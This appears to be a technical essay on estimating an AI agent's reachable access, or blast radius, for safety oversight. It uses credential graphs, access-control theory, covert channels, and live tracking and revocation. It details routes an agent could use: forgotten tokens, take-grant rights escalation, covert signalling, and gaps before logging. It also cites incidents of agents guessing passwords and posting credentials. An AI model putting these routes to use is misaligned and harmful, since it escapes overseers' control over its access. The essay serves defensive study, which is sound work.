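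A few settings can change the estimate substantially even on a much larger map. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, mapped about 4.5 million edges among the machines, accounts and user groups of one organisation in March 2007. They picked 1,000 machines at random and found that an intruder starting from any of 981 of them could take over more than 1,000 others. They then found 78 changes to the settings that would cut the 981 to 453. Nine withdrew administrator rights from large groups, and 69 dealt with automated scripts that logged in with powerful accounts. A team whose map left out only those settings would have put the share of such machines at 45% instead of 98%.

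The 78 changes were to settings, and some of them removed many edges at once. But group size alone was a poor guide to which settings mattered. Only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had administrator rights on any machine.

### What an average hides

Suppose the coding agent uses the forgotten token in 3% of its runs, a rate the company might measure in rehearsals. Its expected reach in one run is then

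5 + 0.03 × 23 = 5.69

The agent reaches 5 systems in 97% of runs and 28 in the rest, an average of 5.69. If this is the only missing connection, 28 is the worst case. Over a year of 200 independent runs, the chance that the agent uses the token at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The average is therefore badly misleading as an estimate for the year, in which the agent will almost certainly gain access to 28 systems.

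A much safer company can also have the same average if its missing connection is a key to one minor system and the agent uses that key often.

| | Token to the hosting platform | Key to one minor system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the agent uses it | 3% | 69% |
| Expected reach in one run | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| Worst case | 28 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one use in 200 runs | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

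Risk analysts know this problem. FAIR Institute's *How Expected Loss Can Be a Misleading Estimate of Risk* multiplies an $8 million loss from a crippling car accident by a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 and gets $400, the same "risk" as minor but likelier damage to a house. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) proposes defining risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* describes a graph with the same purpose, which shows the chance of exceeding each level of damage. For the token, the company could report a 3% chance per run, and a 99.8% chance per year, that the reach exceeds 5 systems, with a maximum of 28.

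The expected reach also changes little with how often the agent uses the token. If the agent used it in 0.3% of runs instead of 3%, the expected reach would fall only from 5.69 to 5.07, but the chance of at least one use in a year would fall from 99.8% to 45%.

These yearly figures assume that runs are independent. Suppose instead that one in ten versions of the model uses the token in 30% of its runs and the rest never use it. The average is still 3%, but a company that keeps one randomly chosen version all year has only about a 10% chance that the token is ever used. If it has a version that uses the token, it should expect about 60 such runs that year.

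A few tasks may also carry most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. When the queries were harmful requests to language models, a method that extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries gave too low a forecast 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A team testing an agent would therefore do better to repeat the tasks most likely to lead it to seek new access, such as those with missing data, than to rely on the average task.

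### When several routes depend on one key

If several routes lead to the same system, the team has to combine their probabilities. Security researchers do this with probabilistic attack graphs, which show how an intruder could move from one system to the next and how likely each step is. The simplest graphs use the same formula we used for the two routes to the package registry. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) applies that formula to a design for water treatment plants.

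The routes often depend on one another because they use the same credential. GitGuardian found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine, so suppose that eight files contain the hosting token. The agent has a 20% chance of finding and trying each copy, and there is a 50% chance that the token still works. If it doesn't, all eight routes fail, so the agent's chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁸), or about 42%. The formula treats the routes as independent, each with a 10% chance of success, and gives 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, which is higher than the chance that the token works.

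Models of how attacks spread have also often left out dependence. *Cyber Epidemic Models with Dependences* (Xu, Da and Xu, 2016) shows that this can make the results "unnecessarily restrictive or even incorrect".

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) also assumes independence, and acknowledges that an attack with a single stolen credential can violate that assumption. Its blast-radius estimate is the share of a network that an intruder would take over, averaged over every starting point. This average is a poor fit for agents because it can hide a large change at one starting point. The company has 41 possible starting points, including the agent. If the agent always used the token and nothing else did, the company-wide estimate would rise by only 23 / 41², or 1.4 percentage points.

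Bayesian attack graphs handle shared causes properly. They make the chance of reaching each system depend on what the intruder has already obtained, so the 50% chance that the token works enters the calculation once instead of eight times. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calculates the result exactly, while *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) approximates it to cover larger networks. Attack graphs can also contain loops. For example, the build server may be able to change the repository that holds its instructions. Homer et al. point out in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks* that such loops are common and that standard Bayesian methods can't handle them directly. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) offers a way to include them.

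All of this requires the team to know how the steps depend on one another. If it doesn't, it can use the upper bound in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026), which is the sum of the probabilities of all the events that could expose a system. This bound holds under any form of dependence, as long as the team has included every route. For the eight copies, it is 8 × 0.1, or 80%, while the true figure is 42%. The bound is much closer to the true figure when each event is rare.

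### Chains of credentials

So far, the map has shown everything behind the hosting platform. But each system the agent reaches may hold more credentials that nobody has recorded. Let m be the average number of new systems that the agent gets into from each system it reaches. Starting from 5 systems, it gains 5m more, then 5m² from those, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

5 + 5m + 5m² + … = 5 / (1 − m)

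This gives 10 systems for m = 0.5 and 25 for m = 0.8. When m is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound, so only the size of the environment limits the spread, although a chain can still die out by chance.

Missing connections change the estimate more as m approaches 1. Suppose the map of a large network leaves out about 1 in 20 of the usable connections, scattered at random. If the true m is 0.475, the team calculates about 0.45 and expects a reach of 9.1 systems instead of 9.5, an error of under 5%. If the true m is 0.95, the team calculates about 0.90 and expects a reach of 50 systems instead of 100, an error of 50%.

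Individual chains also vary widely around these averages. If the number of new systems follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the total for m = 0.8 has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 22.

### The threshold in random networks

Random networks change abruptly at the same point. When a large number of systems are connected in random pairs, they form many small, separate groups as long as each system has fewer than one connection on average. Erdős and Rényi observed in 1960 that a single giant group appears once the average passes one. *Disease Transmission on Random Graphs Using Edge-Based Percolation* (2024) uses this result to model disease.

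The link to credential chains is direct. Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, give the average size of the group containing a randomly chosen system, when each has z connections on average and z is below 1. It is 1 / (1 − z), which is the chain formula for one starting system with z in place of m. Above the threshold, the giant group's share S of the network satisfies

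S = 1 − e^(−zS)

The connected share of the network is about 18% at z = 1.1, 58% at z = 1.5 and 80% at z = 2. It passes half at about z = 1.39, so a network becomes mostly connected a little above the threshold. Credentials give access in one direction only, but Newman and colleagues show that networks with one-way connections have the same kind of threshold.

These figures assume that connections are spread fairly evenly. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, examined 33,105 code changes by AI agents and counted two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. A randomly chosen change had about 2.6 links on average, but a change reached by following a link had about 108 other links, because links tend to lead to heavily connected changes. Using the 2.6 average would therefore understate a spreading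 fault's possible routes by a factor of about 40. These link counts are pooled across 2,731 repositories, so they don't describe any single repository.

The same effect arises with credentials if the systems that many keys open also hold many keys, as a build server or hosting platform may well do. A team should therefore measure m at the systems an agent is likely to reach, instead of averaging over all the team's machines.

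The estimate also has to add up different kinds of connection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) combines technical connections, such as shared credentials, with requests that one agent makes and another accepts. Suppose each compromised agent affects 0.6 others through credentials and 0.5 through requests. The compromise would die out through either route alone, but the combined figure is 1.1, so it could keep spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar invented example with two groups of agents. The figures within the groups are 0.75 and 0.45, but spread between the groups brings the overall figure to 1.09.

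### Where the chain model fails

At the company with 40 systems, m = 0.9 would give an expected reach of 50, which is more systems than the company has. In practice, m falls as the agent spreads, because more of the keys it finds are for systems it can already access. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured an attack spreading among AI agents, reports early and late spread separately for this reason. It also found that the spread was very uneven. Of the agents affected in the first 30 time steps, 43% did not pass the attack on, while the 20% that spread it most caused 62% of the onward cases.

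Real networks are also clustered, so several routes often lead to the same place, and some steps in a chain lead to places it has already reached. In Russo's simulations, spread always became self-sustaining at a higher crossing probability than the formula predicted. The difference was about 21% in simulated networks of 30,000 changes matched to the real data. Russo warns against treating this as a safety margin, because a dense cluster can sustain spread inside a network whose overall figure looks safe.

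The assumption that fits agents worst is that they follow edges at random. Suppose the coding agent finds ten keys and needs only one. Nine open one system each, and the tenth opens the hosting platform and the 22 systems behind it. A random choice adds 3.2 systems on average. An agent that prefers the key with the broadest access adds 23, about seven times as many. An agent that picks the narrowest key that works adds only one, and if that lets it finish its task, it has no reason to go on. So m depends on the task and the model as well as on the network, and assuming random choice can make the estimate too high or too low.

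### What a team can measure and what it has to guess

A team can calculate where each recorded edge leads, as Dunagan and colleagues did, and scan its machines for working credentials. The Shai-Hulud 2 data showed roughly one working credential for every two machines, so m would be near 0.5 if each credential opened one new system and the agent used them all. This estimate is very rough, because some credentials open dozens of systems and an agent will ignore others.

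Completed chains give a better estimate of m. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) estimates both the average spread of a disease and its unevenness from the sizes of outbreaks that died out, without tracing who infected whom. Suppose that 50 rehearsals each start from one system and that the agent reaches 125 systems in total, including the starting systems. It reached the other 75 through onward steps, so m is about 75 / 125, or 0.6. These rehearsals need planted keys that open copies of the real systems, because keys that open nothing would end every chain at the first step.

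For known software flaws, *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates from past data how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. These estimates describe attackers in general rather than a particular agent. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) instead divides each flaw's severity score by ten, so a score of 8.8 becomes a probability of 88%. Severity doesn't measure likelihood, so that probability is a guess. Flaws that nobody has discovered, like some of those in the Hugging Face incident, have neither score.

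The team also has to guess how strongly the edges depend on one another, how often colleagues will grant an agent's requests, and how a new model will choose among the keys it finds. Taipale and Lainio present their probabilities as assumptions about a scenario. Russo tried to measure how often a fault crosses from one code change to another by planting faults in 20 recorded pairs of changes. He could reconstruct 17 pairs, but none produced a usable measurement. A recorded change can't react to a planted fault, so measuring that probability will take live agents.

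## Can anyone calculate in advance everything an agent could come to reach?

Rehearsals show what particular agents have done, but a new model may behave differently. A team might therefore want a list, made before the run, of everything an agent could ever gain access to, however it behaves. In the 1970s, computer scientists looked for a way to do this for shared computers, where people created files and gave each other permission to use them. They found that no method can produce an exact list for every set of permission rules. A team can still calculate a list that leaves nothing out, but it may be too long to be much help.

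### A table of rights that changes

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam has created two files and given Joe some access to them:

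| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Each filled cell is an edge, so the matrix is a recorded graph in another form. But the matrix also comes with commands, which are rules for changing it. A command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets anyone create a file and become its owner, and another lets an owner give someone else the right to read the file.

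The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, though it can be harmless, as when Sam wanted Joe to read the file. They recommend first removing from the analysis the subjects that the team trusts not to give the right away. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, because the owner could always give it away. At the company with 40 systems, the team would have to decide whether to remove the administrator who can act on every system.

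The question suits agents because it is about what could happen under some sequence of steps, so answering it doesn't require predicting which steps the agent will choose.

### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system. They showed that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a particular final state.

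The imitation works like this:

1. Each cell of the tape used so far is a subject. It owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right over itself that represents the machine's current state.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes one or more commands that replace the old symbol and state with new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates another subject.

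The right representing the final state appears in the matrix only if the Turing machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof depends on creation in the fourth step. If commands can't create anything, the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents, so an algorithm could in principle check them all. The question is then decidable, but checking may take far too long. With an agent, 40 systems and a single kind of right, the matrix has 41², or 1,681, cells and 2¹⁶⁸¹ possible contents, which is about 10⁵⁰⁶. Better methods avoid some of this work, but Harrison and colleagues show that the problem without creation is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method for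 problems that hard can take exponential time.

The question stays undecidable even in the monotonic case, in which commands never remove rights or anything else, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands because the errors concern only a very restricted class of systems and the link between two versions of the safety question.

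An agent that opens accounts and starts servers adds rows and columns to the access matrix while it runs. An exact search for everything the agent could reach is then not guaranteed to end. Capping the number of accounts and servers would guarantee that it ends, but the search could still take far longer than anyone can wait.

### Rules simple enough to analyse

In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976), Jones, Lipton and Snyder warn that simple protection rules can interact in complex ways that informal arguments miss. For one fixed set of rules, the take-grant model, they found a method for deciding security whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

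*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the model's rules for changing access rights. A subject with the "take" right over a component can copy any right that the component holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a component can give it any right that the subject holds. Subjects can also create components, with any rights over them, and give up rights they have.

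One of Snyder's examples has four nodes, and it works just as well with an agent. Suppose the agent has the grant right over a deployment service, which can write to a production database:

agent → (grant) deployment service → (write) production database

The agent can give rights to the service but can't take any from it, so it seems unable to get write access to the database. The fourth node is a folder that the agent creates. In this model a folder can hold rights, much as a real folder can hold a saved key.

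1. The agent creates the folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The agent gives the deployment service the grant right over the folder.
3. The deployment service gives the folder its right to write to the database.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

The agent can now write to the database directly. Without the folder, neither the agent nor the service could have added an edge to this graph.

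The trick with the folder lets rights travel against the direction of a grant edge, and similar tricks work for take edges. Lipton and Snyder used this in 1977 to prove a simple test for graphs containing only subjects. One subject can gain a right over another if somebody already has that right and a chain of take and grant edges, pointing in any direction, links the two. Passive objects such as files make the conditions longer, but the test still takes linear time. The answer depends only on the starting graph, even though the agent may create any number of components.

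The test assumes that every subject cooperates, and in the third step the deployment service has to give its right away. Snyder also analyzes theft, in which an agent gains a right even though no original holder grants it to anyone. To steal the right here, the agent would need the take right over the deployment service. Nobody has that right, and nobody can create a right over an existing component from nothing, so theft is impossible. If a team can establish that the service never gives away its write access, the answer therefore changes from "possible" to "impossible" without any change to the graph.

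Cloud services have their own access rules, so before using the linear-time test, a team would have to show that the take-grant rules allow everything those services allow. If the take-grant rules leave out even one way of passing on access, the test may underestimate what the agent could reach.

### Permission and authority

A deployment service might not share its write permission with an agent but still write whatever the agent asks. Miller (2006) distinguishes permission from authority for this reason in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation on secure programming. Permission covers only what a program may do directly, while authority includes what it can cause through others. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to change a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file.

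Miller adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which separates gaining the right to read a file from gaining its contents. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox for Baker, perhaps believing that only Baker will see the copy. A third user, Abel, can take Baker's right to read the mailbox and then read the copy without ever having access to the original.

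A blast-radius estimate needs to cover authority, but nobody can generally calculate it exactly, since it depends on how every program involved will behave. Miller proposes calculating sets that are certain to contain it:

actual authority ⊆ bound using some known behaviour ⊆ bound from the graph alone

The graph alone gives a bound that is easy to calculate but often much too large. A team can shrink it by accounting for how some of the programs behave, as with the deployment service. With either bound, the agent can't affect any system outside it, but may or may not be able to affect a system inside it. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

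### Four ways to gain a reference

The bound from the graph works especially well in object-capability systems. In these, a reference to a component is both the means of contacting it and the permission to use it. A program that knows only a component's name or address can't turn this into a reference. According to Miller, a component B can come to hold a reference to a component C in only four ways:

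- B had the reference at the start.
- B created C.
- Something that already had a reference to C created B and gave it a copy.
- Something with references to both B and C sent B a message containing the reference to C.

So every new connection between existing components comes from older connections, and two groups with no references between them can never become connected. The agent can therefore reach at most the group of components linked to it by a chain of references, whichever way each reference points, plus anything that components in this group create. However many servers or helper programs the agent creates, they can't extend this limit to other existing systems, because they get all their references from inside the group.

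Suppose the company with 40 systems rebuilt them all in this way. The coding agent can reach 5 systems. Another 6, such as a dashboard that reads the issue tracker, have references to some of those 5, but the agent has no reference to them. No reference in either direction links these 11 systems to the other 29. The agent can then never affect any of the 29, whichever model it runs, so the bound is 11 of 40, or 27.5%.

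The six extra systems count because they might send the agent's systems a new reference or act on something the agent has written. If the team reads their code and finds that they do neither, the bound falls to 5. This is practical for short programs such as the "caretaker" Miller describes, a few lines of code that pass messages to another component until its owner switches it off. The team can't rule out from the graph alone that the caretaker will hand over the component itself, but anyone who reads the code can see that it won't.

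Nobody can read a language model's code in this way, so the team has to assume the agent may do anything its references allow, and has to rely on the simpler programs around it.

The bound also doesn't cover anything beyond what Miller calls devices, the points where the system meets the outside world, such as a network connection. It therefore leaves out whatever happens on the internet if one of the 11 systems gives the agent access, and whatever happens through an account the agent opens with an outside provider. A company can know every reference a program begins with if it starts the program itself, but not if the program is a service that somebody else is already running.

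### When the text is the key

In an object-capability system, ordinary data doesn't grant access. The agent could read, copy and share a file describing the hosting platform without anyone gaining a reference to the platform. A bearer token breaks this rule because anyone who copies the text also gets the access. The agent can therefore gain access by reading, as well as in the four ways on Miller's list.

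Suppose the company's code repository contains the forgotten token for the hosting platform, and that the platform and the 22 systems it controls are among the 29 outside the bound. An agent that can read that one line of text can reach all 23, although no component has given it a reference to any of them. The bound therefore rises from 11 systems to 34, or 85% of the company's 40.

To make the bound safe again, the team has to treat any channel that can carry text as one that can carry access. In the mailbox example, if Charlie's private file contains a token, Abel gets a copy of the file and can also use the account that the token opens. The message board in the July incident carried access in the same way when agents posted credentials there.

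Miller reaches a similar conclusion about computers on the internet. They can tell each other apart only by the secrets they hold, and a secret is just a string of bits. If one machine sends another all its secrets, the second can do everything the first could. So no design can guarantee that a data channel between machines that don't trust each other will never carry permissions.

Miller's own system for linking machines uses secrets too. It represents each component by a random number too long to guess, so a machine can learn the number only from someone who knows it. This is still a form of introduction, but it can now happen through a file, an email or a phone call. A weak password offers even less protection because an agent can guess it, as Gemini did to get into a company's system.

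Miller describes a system called the Client Utility, which avoids the problem by tying the bits that represent a permission to the channel they arrive on. If that channel is a particular physical wire, a copy of the bits is useless to anyone who can't send messages over it.

Without such a restriction, the bound for an agent that can browse the web is enormous, because it includes every system whose working key somebody has posted publicly.

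### Channels missing from the model

All these calculations cover only the channels in the model. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can use somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data back to its owner. The program might write the data to a file, send it in a message, encode it in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson calls the last of these a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

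Some of his rules cover more ordinary channels. If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program not to leak anything or confine it too. OpenAI's package service failed this test in July because it stored text that agents left for each other and had its own internet access. Applying the rule would not have required knowing the agents' plans.

Lampson doubts that anyone can rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He considers total isolation impractical and suggests limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. Such a limit protects databases much better than keys. At one bit per second, a program could send a 240-bit token (40 characters, each with 64 possible values) in four minutes, while a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years.

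Somebody who knows the token still has to send it, and the agent has to recognize the signal. Two cooperating agents on one machine could do this, but an agent trying to finish its task is much more likely to find a key in an old file. A team should probably deal with readable tokens before it worries about patterns in processor load.

### Does undecidability make the estimate hopeless?

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems, but that those people would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They compared the problem to ambiguity in formal grammars, which no algorithm can detect in every case, although people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. Miller says that readers often mistake the theorem for a claim that nobody can ever calculate safety, and cites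 at least three protection systems where researchers have shown that it can be calculated. Zhu and Wang cite the theorem as a reason to limit their design to registered kinds of resources for which every protected use passes through an enforcement point.

A team can even get a cautious answer for a protection system that has no general exact method:

1. Ignore all deletions, so that rights only accumulate.
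2. Use one placeholder to represent everything that anyone might create.
3. Apply every command whose conditions hold, and repeat until no new right appears.

Commands in the 1976 model check only whether rights are present, so extra rights can never block a command. The calculation therefore includes every right the agent could gain over an existing system. It also has to end, because with the agent, 40 systems, one placeholder and five kinds of right, there are at most 42 × 42 × 5, or 8,820, entries to add. Real services may also check that something is absent, such as a rule denying access, so the team would have to assume that the agent passes every such check.

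This method produces false alarms. Suppose the rules let the agent create one account that can read customer records and another that can publish to the web, but never an account that can do both. The single placeholder has both rights, so the calculation falsely reports a possible leak. Using a separate placeholder for each type of account removes this false alarm, but others remain.

How useful the bound is depends mostly on what the team can rule out. At the company with 40 systems, the same agent could have any of these bounds:

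| What the team has to allow for | Existing systems within the bound |
|---|---|
| Access only through references, and harmless code in the six extra systems | 5 |
| Access only through references, with nothing known about the six | 11 |
| A working token for the hosting platform in the repository | 34 |
| An administrator of every system who may grant the agent's requests | 40 |

Even a perfect method would barely improve the last two rows. The token in the third row works, so the true reach there is at least 28, and the administrator in the fourth row really could agree to anything.

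## Does tracking connections as they appear restore the estimate?

A bound calculated before the run has to cover every connection an agent might gain, so at the company with 40 systems it may have to include all 40. With tracking, the team starts from the recorded graph, adds each new connection as it appears and recalculates the reach. The graph can therefore change during the run, but the estimate still relies on the graph being complete, which now depends on how much of the agent's activity leaves a record and how soon the team sees it.

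### Building a live graph

Most new edges show up in one of four kinds of record:

- Tool-call logs show which commands the agent ran and which systems it acted on.
- Login records show which account signed in to which service, and often which credential it used.
- Cloud audit logs show new servers, accounts and keys, along with their roles.
- Data-flow records show where a piece of text came from and where the agent sent it.

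The team then has to link each event to the run that caused it. An agent may appear under its own name in one log, as the build server in another and as an employee in a third. If the team can't match these names, it will assign some of the agent's edges in the graph to other people and programs.

At the company with 40 systems, part of one morning might look like this:

| Time | Event | Edge added | Reach |
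|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The run begins | None | 5 of 40 systems |
| 10:02 | The agent starts a test server | Agent → server → test database | 6 of 41 |
| 10:09 | The agent opens a file containing the hosting token | Agent → hosting platform | 29 of 41 |
| 10:14 | The agent opens an account with an email service | Agent → email account → customers | 30 of 42, plus 5,000 customers |

The 10:09 edge is the hardest to detect. A tool-call log shows only that the agent opened a file, which it was allowed to do. To add the edge, the tracking software has to find the token in the file's text and look up what it gives access to. Waiting until the agent signs in with the token would avoid false alarms from tokens that no longer work, but by then the agent is already using the connection. It seems better to add the edge when the agent reads the file, and to check immediately whether the token works.

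The order of events matters when investigators use the graph to work out what has already happened. If the agent sent an email at 10:15 and first read the customer records at 10:20, that email can't have contained the records. But the path from the records to the email account still belongs in the estimate for the rest of the run, because the agent could send the records in a later email.

### What FAVA proves

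*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a graph of this kind and checks it before an agent acts. The researchers first looked at the instruction files for coding agents in open-source projects. In 90% of the projects, some rules depended on the order of events, such as not committing code before running the tests. Over 40% had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for a particular purpose. A fixed list of permitted tools can't express rules like these.

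FAVA works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the written task into a structured record of its purpose, the data involved, the actions it allows or forbids, and where data may go. Each entry points to the text or event that supports it.
2. Ordinary code, without a model, converts the record into a graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations. The edges show data flows, required order, and which event led to which.
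3. As the agent works, the system adds what it observes to the graph and never silently drops an earlier restriction.
4. Before any action that has an effect, a solver checks whether the action would break a rule. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the action would break a rule, FAVA blocks it and reports the path responsible.

Suppose the company forbids sending personal data to outside addresses. When the agent reads the test database, FAVA labels the data as personal and also labels any file the agent makes from that data. If the agent then asks to email such a file to an outside address, the solver finds a conflict. Calling the file a summary doesn't remove the label, which only a transformation the company has listed as trusted, such as a specific redaction tool, can do.

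The soundness result shows that if the solver permits an action, the permissions it grants satisfy every rule in the policy, given the graph at that moment. It doesn't show that the language model extracted everything from the task or that the graph contains every data flow. The result also holds only if every relevant effect passes through FAVA's gateway, the systems that carry out an action do no more than FAVA granted, and the company wrote its rules and its list of trusted transformations correctly.

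The assumption about the gateway is hard to meet with a coding agent, which does much of its work by running commands. FAVA's prototype treats each command as a single step and doesn't trace what happens inside it, so a script that contacts five services could appear as one node.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding more sensitive data to the graph cannot turn a refusal into an approval unless someone adds a trusted transformation or records that a required check has passed. But it can turn an approval into a refusal, so a missing edge can make FAVA too permissive.

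The results suggest that collecting the evidence is harder than checking it. FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It was right in all 225 cases from ActPlane, a collection that supplied structured or labelled evidence. In the other 576 cases, which came from two collections of agent tasks, it blocked 497 of 504 violations but also 69 of 72 harmless tasks. It was right in 86.8% of those cases, while a guard that blocked everything would have been right in 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that FAVA deliberately blocks a task when its risk is unclear. That is defensible for safety, but a company would probably switch off a guard that let its agent finish only 3 of 72 harmless tasks.

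### Declared authority

A less demanding option is to record what an agent is supposed to be able to do and update the record at each release. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product, to list an agent's tools, the scope of its credentials, what it remembers, which actions need approval and how much it may do alone. Reviewers can compare two versions to see what changed.

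Dutta and Moharir tested their software by writing records for 13 open-source agents and making 33 changes to those records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval step. The software identified the type of every change. This shows that it can compare two records, but not that a record matches what the agent can actually do.

AgentRiskBOM leaves run-time activity to other tools. Its comparison of releases will show an email tool that a developer gives the coding agent in the next release, but the record won't change if the agent opens an email account at 10:14, between releases. The record would still help a team that keeps a live graph, because it lists which of the agent's actions the company logs. If nobody logs what the agent retrieves, for example, a reviewer can see from the record that the live graph will miss those edges.

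### Can a team close an edge before the agent uses it?

Even a perfect record can arrive too late. Let W be the time between an edge appearing and the team's software recording it, V the time the team then needs to revoke the access, and U the time between the edge appearing and the agent doing harm with it. Tracking prevents the harm only if

W + V < U

Suppose agents at the company gain six new edges an hour and the tracking software scans the logs every 15 minutes. An edge waits 7.5 minutes for the next scan on average, so at a typical moment the number of unrecorded edges is

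6 × 7.5 / 60 = 0.75

If the edges appear independently at random times, the live graph is missing at least one of them about 48% of the time. Logs can also arrive late, and if they take another 10 minutes to reach the software, the average wait rises to 17.5 minutes and the average number of unrecorded edges to 1.75.

The best-known figure for U comes from an intrusion described in Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), in which an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data in five minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that when the agent ran into an error, it adjusted its requests and succeeded about 28 seconds later. Many alerts look for failed requests, but an alert on this failure would have given the team less than half a minute before the successful request.

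Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was one observed case, not an average. Accounts also differ on which software was used, though this doesn't affect the timing. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign that used ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) mentions one in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes another in which a group went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in just under three hours. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds.

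These times don't all start and end at the same kind of event, but they give a range of plausible values for U. With a scan every 15 minutes, the chance of closing an edge in time would be:

| Time before the agent does harm | If revocation takes 2 minutes | If revocation takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 87% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 100% |

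In the five-minute row, revocation takes two minutes, so the scan has to come within the first three. With 15 minutes between scans, the chance of that is 3 in 15. A team could update the graph after every event instead of scanning, which would cut W to seconds and make V matter most.

Revocation is often slow. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models over about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker used a key belonging to METR for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Both periods include the time before anyone noticed. But even if a company notices a leak immediately,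 the key stays active for another three and a half days on average if the company replaces keys only in a weekly maintenance window.

A company could have software revoke keys automatically if it accepts the risk of breaking other programs. Blocking an action before it happens, as FAVA does, avoids the race to revoke a key before the agent uses it.

### Edges that leave no record

Faster software can't record events that never reach the team's logs, and some events are missing because nobody thought to log them. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) give the example of an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then replies to the email. If the log has entries only for reading and sending emails, the run looks fine.

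Two logs of the same run can also record events in a different order. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent acquires a resource and passes the work to a helper. One log may show the agent giving up the resource before the helper started, while another shows this happening after the helper finished. Only one of these logs would then show a violation of a rule against acquiring a resource twice. A live graph has a similar problem, because its estimate of the agent's reach depends on when the log records the agent giving up its access.

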